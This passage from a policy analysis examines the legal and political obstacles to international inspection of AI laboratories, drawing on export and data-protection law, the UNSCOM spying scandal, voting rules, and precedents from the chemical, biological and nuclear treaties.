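China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, defines data as any record of information, which is broad enough to include model weights and training code. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. A company that does so can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the company can lose its business license. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same prohibition to personal information.

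Neither law makes clear whether an international inspectorate counts as a foreign law-enforcement body. A panel that writes research reports presumably does not, but an agency that can find a company in breach of a treaty looks much more like one, so a cautious company would ask before handing anything over.

Other Chinese rules apply regardless of who the recipient is. A company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends abroad data that the authorities classify as "important", or the personal information of more than a million people in a year. For smaller amounts of personal information, it can often use a standard contract or a certificate instead. The Export Control Law of 2020 also covers giving controlled items to foreign organizations and individuals, much like the American rule on deemed exports. China has a separate list of technologies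 whose export it restricts, and in 2020 it added some kinds of AI, including algorithms that personalize recommendations.

For more than a decade, China cited its secrecy and securities laws to keep American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel those companies from the exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors examined audit records in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the American regulator reported complete access. Beijing could evidently authorize foreign inspection once refusal put its companies' American listings at risk. AI inspectors would have less leverage, and they would be seeking files more valuable than audit papers.

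Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must meet the same conditions to send personal data to an international organization as to a foreign country. The European Commission can declare that the recipient protects data adequately, but it did not do so for any international organization until July 2025, when it approved the European Patent Organisation. Without such a declaration, the company needs binding safeguards or one of a few narrow exceptions. Demands for data from foreign courts and regulators are enforceable only if they are based on an international agreement. A laboratory in California that serves European customers has to follow these rules for those customers' records, or risk a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

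The United States had few such limits until April 2025, when a Justice Department rule began to restrict access by China, Russia and several other countries to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The threshold is 10,000 people for health or financial records and 100 for human genomes. The restrictions cover people who work for those governments, but generally not while they are in the United States. The rule applies to commercial arrangements such as sales and employment contracts, so an unpaid inspection might not be covered.

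### One team, two cities

Suppose an international agency, not yet backed by a treaty, sends four inspectors to test unreleased weights and read a sample of customers' usage records. One is Brazilian, one French, one American, and one a Chinese civil servant on loan to the agency. They visit a company in California, then one in Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both companies agree to help. The table shows the permissions they might need.

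| Task | California | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the country | Visas for the foreign inspectors who need them | Visas for the foreign inspectors who need them |
| Examine the weights | If a rule or letter controls the model: BIS licenses for the Brazilian, French and Chinese inspectors and for the agency | Approval under Article 36 if the agency counts as a law-enforcement body; an export license if the model contains controlled technology |
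| Test for weapons knowledge | Possibly a further license from the State Department | Clearance under secrecy law if the model learned from government files |
| Read usage records | European safeguards for European customers' data; a check of the Justice Department rule if the Chinese official will still have access to the records after going home | Possibly approval under Article 41 |
| Bring test questions and computers | None for equipment bought locally | American licenses for advanced chips and any controlled test material; possibly Chinese permission to import encryption equipment |
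| Send results to headquarters | A BIS license if they contain controlled technology | A security assessment, contract or certificate if they contain important or personal data |

If no American rule or letter controls the model, most of the California column no longer applies, and the company could probably show the weights to all four inspectors without a license. That was roughly the position on the morning of June 12, 2026, but by evening a company in Anthropic's situation would have needed several licenses.

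The Hangzhou visit also depends on US export controls. If the agency wanted to run its tests on its own sealed computers, it would have to take advanced American chips to China. Its questions about cyberattacks might need a license as well. The Chinese company could have every approval that Beijing requires and still have to wait for a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

BIS and the other agencies have up to 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president. A Chinese security assessment can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, once the authorities accept the application. An agency that needed both could wait about five months if it applied for one after the other, and might wait three if it applied for both at once. Either wait is far longer than the 30 days the American government has asked for, and many developers would release the model before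 the inspectors arrived.

The agency could save time by leaving the Chinese official out of the first visit and the American official out of the second. Each government would then have to rely on a report about its rival written without help from any of its own nationals.

### Legal remedies

Governments can change these restrictions, so existing export law is a weak reason for a state to refuse a treaty, though it is a very good reason for a company not to act without its government. The most durable remedy is a treaty backed by national legislation. Congress could make it legal for a laboratory to give accredited inspectors what the treaty requires, and could bar BIS from overriding that protection by letter. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) followed it with detailed draft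 rules on samples, records and inspections.

Data laws would need less rewriting, because many already allow sharing under treaties. Chinese authorities may answer foreign requests for data under an international agreement, and a treaty can set the terms on which personal information leaves China. European law recognizes foreign demands based on such an agreement, and the American rule on sensitive data exempts transfers that certain agreements authorize.

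BIS could act sooner by writing a license exception. It already has one, called GOV, for governments and certain international bodies. BIS's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* applies this exception to exports for nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspections, agencies of cooperating governments and the International Space Station. BIS could add a paragraph for AI inspectors without a vote in Congress, but a later administration could also delete it without one. The exception might also fail when inspectors needed it most, since the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June overrides most license exceptions. The drafters would have to state that the new exception applies despite an "is informed" letter.

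An even quicker method would be to exempt inspectors by name, as Commerce did for trusted partners and their foreign employees in the June 26 letter. Commerce could do this for a foreign institute or an international team in a day. The inspectors would then depend on the goodwill of the government whose companies they were inspecting.

Testing on site solves more of the data problem than of the export problem. If customers' records never leave the building, most rules on transfers abroad do not apply, although Articles 36 and 41 still might, because they restrict who receives the data. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, even if nothing crosses the border. The inspectors would therefore have to avoid receiving it, for instance by using a sealed test that gives them only a short result. Alternatively, CAISI could run the agency's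 tests in California, and a Chinese institute could run them in Hangzhou. This would remove most of the legal difficulty, but each rival would have to trust results from the other's government laboratory.

Legal immunity for inspectors would be of limited help. Under an American law of 1945, the president can grant privileges to international organizations in which the United States participates. Officials then cannot search the organization's archives, and courts generally cannot try its staff for their official acts. These protections would keep the police from seizing an inspector's notes, but the laboratory, as the exporter, would still face any prosecution. They would also make it harder to punish an inspector who leaked a secret, because the organization might first have to waive the inspector's immunity. Even a laboratory that had obtained every license in the table would have to trust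 the organization to grant that waiver.

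## Whether international bodies can be trusted to be neutral

Any company or government that opens a laboratory to inspectors has to trust that the organization sending them is neutral. Governments doubt this for several reasons. Inspectors may secretly work for their own governments. Voting rules may let states with opposing interests decide. Or a rival may gradually gain so much influence over the organization's staff, standards and money that the organization serves the rival, which political scientists call *capture*. These concerns need different remedies, since fair voting rules would not prevent inspectors from spying.

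### Whom the inspectors in Iraq worked for

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in its plan for UNSCOM's successor.

UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen to the radio traffic of Iraq's security forces, because they were hiding banned weapons. But the same forces also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same coded frequencies for both jobs. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry scanners that, according to TIME, came from Israeli intelligence. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings.

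In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the messages to its National Security Agency. Only UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy received the results, and only those related to weapons. The United States kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilize Saddam's government. The Washington Post described this in a January 1999 article, which Klevnas passed on to a discussion list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

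American officials replied that UN resolutions called for governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. They blamed Iraq for using the same units to protect its weapons and its ruler, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Their defense is partly convincing, because UNSCOM had asked for the help and could not have decoded the messages alone.

The defense does not cover a second operation, which the Post reported that March. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this eavesdropping took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with its mandate. Ekeus and his successor, Richard Butler, denied knowing about it.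 If that is true, their honesty did not protect Iraq, because the technicians answered to Washington.

Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, before the spying was revealed, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff before American and British air strikes that December. But the scandal destroyed UNSCOM's chance of going back, and Vest and Madsen (1999) consider it the main cause of UNSCOM's end. They also allege that other countries, notably France and Russia, used inspectors as spies. Iraq spied on the inspectors too, bugging their hotel rooms and offices to learn where they would go next, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*.

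In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were to be UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. States could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war.

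The UN lost experienced staff when it replaced UNSCOM with a new commission. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, nearly four years after UNSCOM left, mostly because Iraq refused to accept the new commission.

An AI inspectorate would be tempted to borrow its staff, as UNSCOM did. Most people who can test a frontier model work for the companies that build such models or for a few national institutes. Borrowing them would be quick and cheap, while hiring them on UN contracts would mean competing with frontier laboratories' salaries.

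The inspectorate would also need tips about undeclared data centers, and the governments with the best satellites and spies are the ones it would inspect. A rule that governments can give the inspectorate intelligence but not receive any would keep it from collecting intelligence for them, but would not stop Washington from sharing everything it knew about Chinese sites and nothing about its own. UNSCOM's officials once grew so suspicious that the United States was withholding intercepts that American officials invited them to Fort Meade to look at the raw material.

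### How the voting rule decides the outcome

Even if the inspectors are honest, a governing body has to decide what they check and whether a state has broken the rules. Suppose an agency with 100 member states votes on a proposal to audit every training run above 10^26 operations. Under weighted voting, members have votes in proportion to their computing power. The United States has 75 votes and China has 15, close to their actual shares of computing power in 2025, and the other 98 members have 10 between them.

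The outcome depends on who supports the proposal as well as on the rule. The table compares three line-ups:

- *United States against*: 75 states vote for the proposal and 15 against, while China and nine others abstain. The supporters hold 8 weighted votes and the opponents 76.
- *United States for*: the United States changes sides and nobody else does. The count is now 76 states to 14, or 83 weighted votes to 1.
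- *Most states against*: the United States and 30 others vote for the proposal and 65 against, perhaps because they fear for the open models they use. China and three others abstain. The supporters hold 78 weighted votes and the opponents 6.

| Rule | United States against | United States for | Most states against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; two thirds needed | Passes with 83% | Passes with 84% | Fails with 32% |
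| Votes weighted by computing power; simple majority | Fails with 10% | Passes with 99% | Passes with 93% |
| Two thirds of states, with American and Chinese vetoes | Fails on the American veto | Passes | Fails for lack of votes |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails, since 14 states object | Fails |

Equal voting would allow other countries to impose rules on American laboratories against American wishes, which is what the US government fears most. Weighting votes by computing power has the opposite fault, because the United States would win every vote whatever the other 99 members did. The International Monetary Fund uses a milder form of weighting, based on financial quotas. The United States has about a sixth of the votes there, enough to block the major decisions that need 85 percent of the vote but not to pass anything alone.

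Vetoes let the two leading states block new obligations they dislike, but these states could also use them to block findings that they had broken existing ones. A treaty could remove the veto when the agency is judging the veto-holder's own conduct, but then the leaders would lose protection in the case they care about most. The veto also weakens enforcement elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the IAEA relies on the Security Council to act on its findings, and that the Council's permanent members can shield allies.

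A state with a veto can also let a body start work without supporting it. The Security Council created UNMOVIC by 11 votes to none, but Malaysia and three permanent members, China, France and Russia, abstained. Russia's delegate said that not blocking the resolution did not oblige Russia to accept the use of force to enforce it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). China's delegate doubted that the resolution could be implemented. Iraq therefore knew from the start that the Council was divided.

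Consensus gives every member a veto, so an agency that needed consensus for each update to its rules would seldom keep up with AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization tries consensus first and votes only if that fails, so members can delay a decision to seek a better text, but not indefinitely.

### Who shapes standards, posts and budgets

The US government's evidence that international bodies have been captured comes mainly from technical standards. The American AI Action Plan's complaint about facial recognition has a factual basis. By 2019, the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, led the ITU at the time, and Chinese nationals also headed the UN agencies for food, civil aviation and industrial development.

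This shows influence, but not capture. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, and proposal counts measure companies' effort rather than their results. China also did not keep the top post. In 2022 the ITU's members elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. A state that loses influence in a standards committee can often regain it by sending more engineers.

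China and many developing countries say that Western states dominate international bodies, and they have evidence for it. Every president of the World Bank has been an American and every head of the IMF a European. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat for the main AI committee of ISO and IEC, two leading standards organizations. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former IAEA employee calculates that over two thirds of the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from the richer countries of the Global North or hold one of their nationalities. Most of them also studied at elite universities in North America and Europe.

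Employment and money are better grounds for concern about a scientist's neutrality than an education abroad, which does not make the scientist an agent of the country that provided it. Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

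Opposing camps could cite the same ties as evidence of bias. A developing country might expect company employees to resist regulation, while the Trump administration might expect people close to donors worried about AI safety to favor it.

Arguments about who pays can also mislead. In his 2025 order to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), Trump complained that China contributed nearly 90 percent less than the United States, as quoted in George Mason University's *Withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization, Executive Order 14155* (2025). The American share of compulsory dues was 22 percent, according to AABB's *Trump to Withdraw US From World Health Organization* (2025), and China's was about 15 percent, or about a third less. Most of the remaining gap came from voluntary contributions, which donors can usually reserve for projects they choose. An AI agency that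 depended on voluntary contributions would give its richest donors influence beyond their formal votes.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly tried to prevent several of these problems when it created the panel. Its resolution set out the following procedure:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications from anyone, including people whom governments nominate.
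2. Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and continue to do so if appointed.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, balancing expertise, region and gender. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

More than 2,600 people applied, so about one in 65 succeeded. UN agencies reviewed the candidates, according to NewKerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*. The members serve in a personal capacity and chose two co-chairs, one from a developed country (Yoshua Bengio of Canada) and one from a developing country (Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines), as the resolution requires.

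The Assembly voted on all 40 people at once, so a state could not reject one without opposing or abstaining on the other 39. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Ukraine abstained in February 2026 because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. This procedure prevents rivals from removing each other's scientists from the list, but it gives the Secretary-General considerable power. António Guterres, who chose the current members, is stepping down, and his successor will presumably recommend the next list.

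Critics of the panel's design disagree about what is wrong with it. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* warned that the limit of two members per nationality could exclude some of the best researchers. AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance* questioned whether unpaid membership would suit scientists from poorer countries, and raised the concern that development goals would distract the panel from research. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel, which richer countries strongly opposed. According to Oweke, who represented the developing countries in those talks, the resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. Britain's delegate asked the members to publish those rules.

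Seventy-two of the 193 UN members took no part in the February vote. The Envoy article notes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent most often, and interprets their absence as quiet dissatisfaction. That may be right, but small delegations also miss many meetings because they lack staff, and some countries temporarily lose their vote when they fall behind on dues.

The panel's summary reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered opportunities as well as risks, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Two months later Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked the Security Council to support licenses and compulsory insurance for AI developers. Members are free to hold such views, and almost any expert will have opinions. But a government already suspicious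 of the panel will struggle to separate its findings from Bengio's recommendations.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has answered many of its complaints about international bodies by leaving them.

| Decision | Body | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | World Health Organization | Handling of COVID-19, failure to reform, political influence, high dues |
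| January 2025 | Paris Agreement on climate change | Unfair burden on the American economy |
| February 2025 | UN Human Rights Council | Bias against the United States and Israel; protection of abusive governments |
| July 2025 | UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | Divisive causes; admission of Palestine as a member |
| January 2026 | 66 organizations, 31 of them UN bodies | Waste, duplication, capture, threats to sovereignty |
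| September 2026 | GRECO, a European anti-corruption body | General objections to bodies that exceed their mandates or work inefficiently |

Doubts about neutrality were only one of several reasons for the US withdrawals. Trump expressed them most explicitly about the WHO, which he accused of failing to show independence from its members' political influence in the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio similarly called some of the 66 organizations "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas", but he did not specify which organizations or actors he meant in the statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *US leaves 66 anti-American, useless or wasteful international organisations* (2026).

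The full list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an obvious model for the UN's AI panel, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report weapons transfers. Neither can inspect anyone or give orders. The far more intrusive IAEA and chemical weapons inspectorate are not on the list, so the administration evidently considers more than how much authority a body has. It may be more willing to tolerate an intrusive agency that monitors America's adversaries than a body with no such powers whose reports it dislikes.

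That is encouraging for an AI inspectorate that Washington finds useful, though not for its independence. The administration was still reviewing other memberships when it published the list, and it has since left GRECO, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (ABC News, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States was also set to become the first country to shun its regular UN human rights review completely (Keaten, *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human*, 2026). The staff of a new agency would know that an unwelcome finding could lead their largest member to leave.

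A government that leaves an international body because it believes rivals have captured it can also help bring that capture about. It gives up its vote, stops paying dues and no longer puts forward candidates for senior posts, which leaves more influence to the states that stay.

### Remedies and what they cost

The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors before they start work there, or withdraw its acceptance later. Under an AI treaty, a government could use the same right to keep suspected spies out of its laboratories, but also to exclude skilled inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group assigned to the country, according to the agency's director general. A treaty could limit each state to a few refusals a year and forbid new ones once an inspection has been announced. The inspecting body would still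 need a reserve of AI specialists, who are scarce.

If an American and a Chinese inspector work on a mixed team, each can watch the other, and neither government has to rely on the other's account. But each inspector also sees inside the rival country's laboratories. Sending only citizens of third countries would avoid this, although many of the best-qualified candidates will have worked for American companies. Mixed teams are also slow to assemble when members from different countries need separate export licenses.

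The UN panel has no budget of its own and relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. UNMOVIC's funding was more secure because it came from Iraqi oil revenue, so no member state could cut it by withholding money. An AI agency could build a reserve instead. If it spent $200 million a year and its largest member paid 22 percent, that member's departure would leave an annual gap of $44 million, which a reserve of $400 million would fill for nine years. But a reserve would also weaken members' control, because they could no longer use the budget to restrain an agency that drifted from its mandate.

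The IAEA's board has 35 members, and the outgoing board normally chooses 13 of them because they lead in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. An AI board with similar guaranteed seats would give the United States and China early sight of every proposal and time to find allies. They could still lose a vote, and other members would resent a privilege based on technology they lack. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a council of 40 states alongside a smaller committee of experts. The council would try to approve reports by consensus, but if that failed, 27 states could approve one. Governments would listen to the scientists, but the scientists would lose some freedom to publish findings that governments disliked. Approval also takes time. The climate panel, whose member governments approve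 its summaries, needs six to seven years for each cycle of reports.

States could give an agency's secretariat no policy powers. Its technical staff would report only facts, such as a count of 41,000 chips at a site that had declared 40,000, and a board of governments would decide whether this was a breach. A rival would then gain less by capturing the staff, but the board could ignore their reports for years. Rost notes that the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach in June 2025, long after the underlying violations.

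This division of labor works better for counting chips than for testing models, because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Staff who may report only what they can prove will have to leave out some of their most important suspicions, but if they may report suspicions, governments will again question their loyalties.

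## How earlier inspection treaties protected secrets

Contrary to a common argument against AI inspections, great powers have let foreign inspectors into sensitive military sites. International inspectors spent years at American and Russian chemical weapons depots, and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of an American missile factory. In both cases the hosts had already agreed to give up the weapons being inspected, and the treaties let them keep much of the rest secret.

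### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, bans chemical weapons. Members declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly visit the declared military and industrial sites to check the declarations, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents in all. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

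A government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at a site it had not declared. Any member may therefore ask for a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. No citizen of either country may serve on the team. The accuser may send an observer, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. For an undeclared site, the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets this timetable:

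1. The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country.
2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. Within 36 hours of arrival, the host brings the team to the perimeter.
4. If they disagree about where the perimeter runs, they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate.
5. The host lets the team in no later than 108 hours after its arrival.
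6. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

The host may thus have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in. It could clean a laboratory in that time, but traces of chemicals can remain in walls, drains and soil. The inspectors may also take air and soil samples around the perimeter as soon as they reach it.

Inside the site, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see under *managed access* rules. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that a sample doesn't reveal the recipe for a new explosive. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose. If a base has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter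 five, they have a one-in-four chance of picking any particular one, and the host can't control which ones they pick.

A host that restricts access, for example by covering a machine, must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides has nothing to do with the alleged violation. It might do this by lifting part of the cover. The host may protect its national security but may not use that right to conceal a breach. Before the OPCW issues its final report, the host can ask it to leave out confidential facts unrelated to chemical weapons.

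The United States first demanded inspections "any time, anywhere" but dropped the demand during the negotiations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, counts this as a unilateral concession. Dropping the demand also protected American bases, which would have been open to the same surprise visits.

### The conditions Washington added

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, but attached 28 conditions, as Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, told the senators. Three of the conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) protect secrets directly:

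- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If the owner of a site withholds consent, a routine inspection needs only an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal one, based on probable cause.
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American trade secret and causes a financial loss, the OPCW's head has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual dues until the matter is settled.

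In 1998 Congress gave the president a broader power, under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, to refuse any inspection in the United States that "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The president may also reject individual inspectors, and the Code bars courts from reviewing the decision.

These rules weaken challenge inspections considerably. To get a criminal warrant, the government would have to show a judge good reason to suspect a crime before inspectors had looked for evidence of one. The president's power to refuse an inspection also goes beyond managed access, under which a host can limit what inspectors see but must still let them in. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty think a refusal would violate one of its basic premises. They also worry that other countries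 could use the American rules as an excuse to adopt their own.

No president has had to decide whether to use the power. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the convention took effect. The Senate had instructed the president to seek one urgently if there was persuasive evidence of a violation that threatened American security. The United States has since accused both Russia and Syria of breaking the convention, but it has not requested a challenge inspection of either. Governments have preferred to request special missions, such as those in Syria.

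Many members have also not prepared for a challenge inspection. In May 2025, 51 had yet to name the airport or other entry point that a team would use, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies for inspectors. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating. But the convention is much better evidence that great powers will accept routine visits to declared sites than that they would open undeclared sites to inspectors who suspected them of cheating.

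### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, and by 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise text. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text on July 25, 2001, and the talks collapsed.

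In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that the protocol's inspections would put secrets at risk without catching cheats. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognizable plants, and finding an undeclared one is already grounds for suspicion. But almost any sizable biology laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list changed frequently. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information.

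Mahley also said that a visitor to a drug factory could estimate the company's market from the size of its equipment and learn how it kept costs down from the way it arranged production. The draft let companies hide such things, but a company that hid a lot could look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government might exploit the suspicion. The same problem can arise wherever a treaty relies on managed access.

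The stakes were higher for military research, and the United States had the largest biodefense program any participant had described. If it declared only part of the program, others could use the same gaps to hide weapons work, but full declarations by everyone would, Mahley said, make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". That September, American newspapers reported that government agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research.

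In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Even an imperfect inspectorate might have made cheating slower and more expensive, and some trial visits would have made it easier to judge Mahley's warning about lost secrets. The protocol also faced obstacles besides US opposition. According to Mahley, one delegation wanted to delete the protection of business secrets from the text, and there were calls to end separate export controls once the protocol took effect.

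Four years earlier, the same country had accepted some risk to its secrets in order to inspect chemical plants. It refused to do the same for biology largely because it expected to learn little in return. Governments may therefore object less strongly on grounds of secrecy if inspectors can reliably find what they are looking for.

### Civilian nuclear sites and the military exclusion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the countries it recognizes as nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008). In the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons objected to a burden that the nuclear powers escaped. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to inspection too. Under the resulting agreement, the United States decides which sites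 are eligible and the IAEA chooses among them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 2009 the list had included more than 200 facilities it licensed, and four of them were sending accounting data to the IAEA.

After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol giving its inspectors wider access, including visits at short notice. The American version, which took effect in January 2009, excludes any case in which inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to associated places and information, as quoted in the NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S.–IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The United States may also use managed access in connection with such activities.

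Congress had already made the exclusion more concrete in a 2006 law, under which no Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance may be declared to the IAEA or inspected under the protocol, according to the U.S. Code. The U.S. Code section *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling* also forbids inspectors to take environmental samples at a particular American site unless the president first makes several findings, including that the sampling would help the IAEA detect hidden nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons.

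The word "direct" makes the national-security exclusion in the American protocol with the IAEA narrower than the Council of Europe's exemption for AI activities "related to" national security, though in practice the United States decides when the exclusion applies. Other countries can accept this because they already know that the United States has nuclear weapons and do not rely on the IAEA to find out. Under a cap on AI training, the excluded sites would be the ones where a breach mattered most, so the American protocol is a poor model for checking such a cap.

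### Checking plutonium without seeing it

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on how inspectors could confirm that each container held plutonium from nuclear weapons without learning secret details about it. Both countries had such plutonium left over and might place some of it under permanent IAEA monitoring, so that neither could use it in weapons again.

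Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the machine that the three parties designed. The host places a closed container in a shielded chamber, where detectors measure its neutrons and gamma rays. A computer then answers three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
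- Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

The inspector sees only a yes or a no. Weapon-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239. If a sample were 93 percent plutonium-239 and 7 percent plutonium-240, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 would be 7/93, or about 0.075. The sample would pass, and the inspector would not learn how far below the limit the ratio was.

An *information barrier* surrounds the detectors and computers. Its shielding blocks electronic signals. The computers have no hard drives and keep measurements only in memory that goes blank without power, and a separate circuit cuts the power if anyone breaks in. With unclassified plutonium, an inspector can run the machine in an open mode that shows all the data. The measuring equipment is connected to the security circuits only through its power supply, so it should work the same way on the secret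 containers.

Inspectors still had reason to worry that a host might have rigged the machine to give the right answers. They would normally test it on samples typical of the stockpile, but those were secret. American engineers built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. They struggled with faults that appeared only in the secure mode, when the machine gave no diagnostic information. At a 2014 seminar, Thomas Shea, who had led the IAEA's work on the project, still described the problem of authenticating instruments as unresolved, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

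The project also produced a model agreement that either country could have signed with the IAEA. In 2002 the governments declared the work a success and closed the project, leaving each country to negotiate its own agreement. Those negotiations never took place. Scientists demonstrated another prototype in 2009, but the politicians had already lost interest. At the seminar, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood argued that the project showed inspectors could verify classified material without putting a state's security at risk. Her reading of the design is fair, but no government tested it in a real inspection. The outcome suggests that good verification equipment may not be enough for AI oversight either.

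### Rivals at each other's factory gates

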